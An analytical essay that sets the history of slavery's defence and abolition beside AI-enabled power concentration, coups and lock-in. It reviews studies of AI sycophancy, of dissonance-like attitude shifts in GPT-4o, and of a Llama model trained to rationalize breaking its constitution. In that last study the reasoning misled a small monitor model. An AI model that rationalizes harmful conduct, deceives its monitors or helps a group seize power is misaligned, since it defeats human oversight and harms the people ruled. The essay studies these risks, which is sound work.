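Slavery ended in the British West Indies after Parliament overruled the planters, and in the American South after the slaveholders lost to an army that included almost 180,000 Black soldiers, many of whom had escaped from slavery. Nobody had to persuade either group that slavery was wrong. People who ruled with the help of AI might not need troops, voters or workers. If they convinced themselves that their rule was right, outsiders would then have fewer ways to overrule them. An AI system that ruled in its own right might have no reason to rationalize its rule.

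### Rulers who no longer need the ruled

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper argues that this need pushed governments to educate their people and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs many people's cooperation. If AI did the work and the fighting, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted. People could still vote for a while, but their votes would have less influence on the government.

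They similarly argue that an ideology could do only so much harm in the past, because it needed enough living people to believe it and pass it on. That limit would disappear if AI systems could spread and maintain an ideology by themselves.

Southern slaveholders needed a great deal of cooperation to maintain their hardened proslavery doctrine. They relied on ministers to preach it, postmasters to hold back abolitionist pamphlets, and whites without slaves to vote for it. With an AI system to read the mail, they would not have needed the postmasters' cooperation.

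Slavery also complicates the argument. Planters enslaved people because they depended heavily on their labor. Needing people's work led rulers to give them schools and votes in some countries and to whip them in others. That need helped the ruled most when they could withhold their work, as Brazilian slaves did by walking off the plantations. AI could therefore take away both the ruled people's bargaining power and the rulers' main reason for exploiting them. The expulsion of Indians from Georgia and the Gulf states may be a closer precedent than plantation slavery, since the settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until ordinary necessities become unaffordable.

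*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. But AI depends on power plants and chip factories, which need a working society around them. Until machines can run all of these, engineers and electricians could still refuse to run them.

### Seizing power and keeping it

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster route to seizing power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to take over a government now has to win over soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems could replace many of them. Davidson and his colleagues worry about systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group having sole access to the most capable AI.

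Replacing soldiers with AI could make an unlawful order much more likely to be obeyed. Suppose an order needs 1,000 soldiers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of a single AI system replace them, and the system has the same 1 percent chance of refusing, the copies will all decide alike, so the chance that all of them obey is 99 percent. These invented numbers exaggerate the contrast, because real soldiers influence one another and a coup can survive a few refusals. If the system reliably refused, however, every copy would refuse. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups.

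Once in power, such a group might stay there for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that people could store a detailed statement of their values digitally without losing any of it, then build AI-run institutions to pursue those values faithfully. They thought such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power backed it. The Confederates tried to lock in slavery through their 1861 constitution, which barred any law impairing property in slaves. It lasted four years because the Union army was stronger. A lock-in backed by AI would be dangerous partly because there might be no opposing force strong enough to end it.

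A ruler in this position might say little in his own defense. Calhoun and the other defenders of slavery wrote largely for white Southerners, whose loyalty slaveholders needed. A ruler who needed nobody's loyalty would have little reason to publish such defenses. Like the unchallenged orders Mannheim described, his rule could do without a theory. His beliefs might therefore never harden, yet he might treat people worse than the planters did. If he rationalized at all, he would do it for his own comfort.

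### Whether abolition had to happen

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the end of slavery was not inevitable. If he is right, the timing of any lock-in matters a great deal, because rulers could make their institutions permanent before a reform that depends on luck happens.

*Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes the historians' dispute behind this claim. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s showed that the slave economy had stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. The historian Christopher Brown, on whom MacAskill relies heavily, later called the abolition movement's origins "deeply contingent". He emphasized the American Revolution, which made slavery a political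 subject and led Britons to ask what their empire was for. Various people then found abolition useful, including Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted a firmer group identity.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown explains why the campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s rather than earlier. That is a narrower question than whether slavery would have ended without the campaign. If the campaign had missed its chance in 1787, it might have had another in 1820, but there is no way to test this.

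MacAskill also deliberately left out slave resistance. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, he says he is looking only at the part of the story that is hard to explain, and he cites Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance aren't mysterious. This is reasonable for his purpose, since slaves always had reason to resist, and their resistance alone can't explain why an abolitionist movement arose in Britain when it did. But rulers with AI might be able to suppress resistance far more thoroughly than planters could, and reform would then depend even more on the rulers' own consciences.

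The British public could condemn slavery without giving up much, and it had power over the planters. A small group that controlled the most powerful AI might also have no such public above it.

### Whether abundance would make rulers generous

The hopeful reply is that AI would make its owners so rich that decency would cost them almost nothing. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, sets out the reasoning. As people get richer, their desire to spend on themselves fades, while their desire to do good fades more slowly or not at all. With enough money, even someone who cares only a little about doing good would spend nearly everything on it.

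Suppose an extra dollar spent on himself is worth 1,000,000 divided by what he already spends on himself, and a dollar spent on others is always worth 1. He keeps the first $1 million and gives away the rest. With $2 million he gives half, and with $1 billion he gives 99.9 percent, although his values haven't changed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force, but they doubt that selfish wants always fade. Somebody might want twice as many years of bliss twice as much, or want more galaxies the way a collector wants coins. He might want grander monuments than his rival's, and no amount of wealth would satisfy both of them. Their evidence on today's rich is discouraging too. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn some $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that income. (Some may be planning to give later,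 so the figure could understate their generosity.)

The historical cases support part of the hopeful reply. Compensation made it easier for West Indian planters to give up their slaves, and Philadelphia merchants, who could afford to hire workers, freed theirs before artisans did. Southern planters also grew rich, but because their wealth came from slavery, it gave them more to defend. People who got rich from AI would not depend on exploiting anyone's labor in this way, and they could treat others well without giving up their income.

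Rank differs from wealth because one person can gain it only if someone else loses it. White Southerners valued rank as well as money, and abundance would not reduce people's stake in keeping their rank. It could even make rank more important, since people who already have everything else may compete harder for it.

### Advisers who could tell a ruler he was wrong

When Moorhouse and MacAskill circulated drafts of their essay, a surprising number of readers thought that even a world dictator had a good chance of bringing about an excellent future. They reasoned that, under the right conditions, he would work out what was truly valuable and want to pursue it. AI advisers might make this more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy, and machines might do it much better. AI advisers could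 also correct the factual mistakes behind much moral disagreement.

Forethought gives several reasons why a ruler might ignore such advice. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. A ruler might let his AI reflect only within his religion, or only on the interests of his own group. He might also not care what he would think after a million years of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who buys his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after long reflection, he would conclude he should spend the money on strangers.

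They also argue that the correct morality, if there is one, may require things far from what people want to do. If believing a moral truth makes people act on it, a ruler might prefer not to learn it, much as Rabin's rule-follower declined a free inquiry. If believing it doesn't make people act, he could learn it and carry on as before, just as Jefferson kept owning slaves though he understood the case against slavery about as well as any adviser could have explained it to him.

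Much past moral change came from outside pressure but later looked like the result of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which the US government had pressed hard to give up polygamy. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler with no equals would not face this kind of outside pressure.

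Wronged people have also had to speak up for themselves, and future rulers might ensure that nobody does. According to Forethought, people could design digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it. Such servants would never contradict a belief like Dew's that slaves are merry, so their owners could keep believing it for much longer, whether or not the servitude was wrong.

AI advice could even make rationalizing easier. Slaveholders had Stringfellow's catalog of Bible passages, but an AI system could write a ruler a new defense every day, tailored to his own doubts. In Rabin's model, easier rationalizing would make the ruler behave worse.

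Whether AI advisers would rationalize domination depends partly on whether they challenge the people they advise. Researchers call a model's tendency to side with its user sycophancy. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which models dropped correct answers when users objected, or affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict depending on who was asking. An adviser like that would have agreed with both Calhoun's defense of slavery and Garrison's opposition to it. The paper also cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI.

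Wang and Koch's own experiments show that models don't yield to every argument. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and asked for an answer from 1 to 7, then presented an argument for a different answer. When the argued position was one or two steps from the model's own, models typically moved 30 to 50 percent of the way toward it. At four or more steps, they moved only 7 to 24 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the argued position in 157 trials at those distances.

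This would protect a ruler's AI adviser against a sudden monstrous request better than against a series of small ones, though Wang and Koch didn't test a series. It would also make the adviser discount a radical critic who was right, such as someone in 1750 who demanded freedom for every slave, a position far from what most people thought.

### What an AI ruler would need in order to rationalize

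The human cases suggest that an AI system would harden its beliefs under criticism only if it had something to lose, a wish to see itself as good, and an audience. A system has something like a stake if training has disposed it to bring about results that people might prevent. Its audience is its users, its developers, and the other AI systems that check its work.

Whether an AI wants to be good is the hardest thing to establish. Developers train models to describe themselves as helpful and harmless, which could produce a system that checks its conduct against a standard or one that only describes itself that way.

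A system without that wish could dominate people without deceiving itself about it. In Rabin's approach, if the landowner in the earlier example felt no guilt, he would demand 90 hours of unpaid labor instead of 60, while believing, correctly by his own honest standard, that none were acceptable. He would treat his tenants worse than the self-deceiving landowner did.

Moral criticism would not influence a system that didn't care about being good. The system would learn from its critics only that they were displeased, and people could change its conduct only by retraining or stopping it. The Quaker visitors, by contrast, could offer slaveholders a way back to good standing because the slaveholders wanted it. So a wish to be good seems worth having in a powerful AI, even though it makes rationalization possible. In the landowner example, any guilt at all leads the landowner to demand fewer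 than 90 hours, however skilled he becomes at fooling himself.

### GPT-4o's essays on Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, the psychologists Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, changes its stated attitudes to fit what it has just done, as people supposedly do under cognitive dissonance. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject. They then told it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four questions.

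After a first study with 150 trials, they ran a second with 900. In half of those trials they ordered the model to write a particular essay, and in the other half they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The table gives the average rating in standard deviations above or below the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
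| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated subject | −0.10 | about 0 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of Putin essay grew from 1.76 to 2.32 when the model supposedly had a choice. Lehr and colleagues think this effect resembles human cognitive dissonance and suggests that the model has something that functions like a self. To check whether the model had simply written better essays when given a choice, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays on Putin. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the result.

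Cummins and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in a published commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that language models respond to whatever text is in front of them, so a favorable essay makes later answers more favorable. They report that GPT-4o's ratings shifted with the tone of an essay no matter who had written it. Lehr and colleagues responded in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also say that new data invalidated the critics' evidence.

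The critics' explanation fits the large shift seen when the model was ordered to write an essay, as Lehr and colleagues had acknowledged it might. It less easily explains the extra shift seen when the model was given a choice. But the instructions also differed between the two conditions, and the critics point out that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's answers a great deal.

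Oddly, GPT-4o showed the textbook pattern more clearly than people did in the 39-laboratory replication, where choice made no significant difference. The model may have learned the pattern from decades of writing about dissonance rather than from anything common in human behavior.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated people built from language models, each making decisions based on one of three psychological theories, including dissonance. A minimal version without any such theory showed no attitude change in any experiment, so language models don't produce it in every setup.

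Wang and Koch found a related effect when they took an answer that a model didn't favor and falsely presented it as the model's own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. GPT-4o came to favor the answer in 91 percent of trials when told it was its own, 44 percent when told it was the user's, and 17 percent when told it was another AI's. Most of the difference came from the word "your". Newer models were much less susceptible, and favored an answer presented as their own in only 12 to 42 percent of trials.

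When Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original answer, some models kept the planted answer instead. GPT-4o did so in 26 percent of the cases in which it had adopted the planted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47 percent. A model can therefore keep defending a moral position that it didn't reach by itself and has nothing to gain from. This looks more like consistency than like a plantation owner protecting his property.

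### Reasoning toward a trained answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, came closer to the planter's situation by training a habit into a model and then telling it that the habit was wrong. They used reinforcement learning on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. In one setting they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In each of four others they rewarded it for recommending one kind of option: risky, safe, immediate payoff or delayed payoff. Over ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it to prefer the best-scoring answer to the worst.

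Then they gave the model a "constitution", a list of principles prescribing the opposite behavior. As training went on, the model followed the constitution less and more often generated arguments that its answer was consistent with it. In one case, its reasoning was that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the essay would anger people and lead them to fight racism. A model trained to prefer quick rewards turned down a larger delayed one on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

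To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also rated 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of Gemini's. Gemini's ratings rose steadily during training in all five settings.

The model's reasoning also misled a monitor. When a second copy of Llama 3 8B was given only the constitution and the final answer, it often detected the violation. When it was also given the reasoning, it approved some of the same answers, and these mistakes became more common with training. Gemini made this mistake in no more than 2 of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll warn that companies often use small models as monitors because they are cheap and fast.

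The setup encouraged some of this behavior, since the prompt in four of the settings asked the model for its own view of the right answer before it went through the principles. A stricter prompt made the model obey more, though in most settings it still obeyed less as training continued. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and trained it entirely on examples that conflicted with the later rules, which no AI company would do on purpose.

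The experiment shows rationalization but not hardening, because nobody compared the trained model's behavior with and without the constitution to see whether being told it was wrong made it behave worse. The model also did not need to feel guilt to rationalize. Training had determined what it would do, the prompt required it to discuss its principles, and it wrote text connecting its actions to those principles. Some Southern ministers may have defended slavery in much the same way, starting from a practice they took for granted and a Bible they had to cite.

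*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had earlier reported something similar in models trained to please users, calling it "RL-induced motivated reasoning." The paper cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. Howe and Carroll treat that as a separate problem. A model could accurately report reasoning that was biased from the start, as a sincere planter could.

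Researchers can check an AI system for this bias by examining its internal activity, which historians can't do with a planter. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring one answer. The models often switched to the hinted answer and then justified it without mentioning the hint. The researchers trained simple detectors, called probes, on the models' internal activity. Probes applied before a model began reasoning predicted rationalization about as accurately as another AI detected it by reading the full reasoning afterward. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate than the AI reader.

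Sellers and Foster could only argue over whether slaveholders felt guilty, but a probe might show whether a model had reached its conclusion before it gave its reasons. Probing requires access to the model's internals, so if a ruling group owned the AI, the group's critics would probably have to judge the AI by what it wrote.

### How a justification could spread among AI systems

AI systems that worked together could pass their excuses on to one another, as people do in Rabin's model. Wang and Koch tested part of this by having a model discuss a dilemma with three copies of itself, whose positions the researchers had assigned. The two less capable models steadily lost confidence in their original answer as more copies disagreed. The five more capable ones held to theirs as long as at least one copy agreed, and three of them grew more confident when one copy agreed than when all three did.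 When every copy disagreed, the less capable models gave up their answer in 91.5 percent of trials and the more capable ones in 41.5 percent.

One dissenter therefore made a large difference, as in Kuran's account of how people fall silent. A ruling class has at least a few dissenters like Coles, but a group of AI systems might have none if a developer gave them all the same training.

Excuses could also pass from one generation of AI to the next. Kulveit and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney in early 2023. Conversations posted by users and articles by journalists ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. A well-written defense of AI rule could spread the same way, and later models would learn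 it from the start, as children in the South learned the defense of slavery. Nobody has yet tested whether a model trained on an earlier model's excuses becomes harder to correct.
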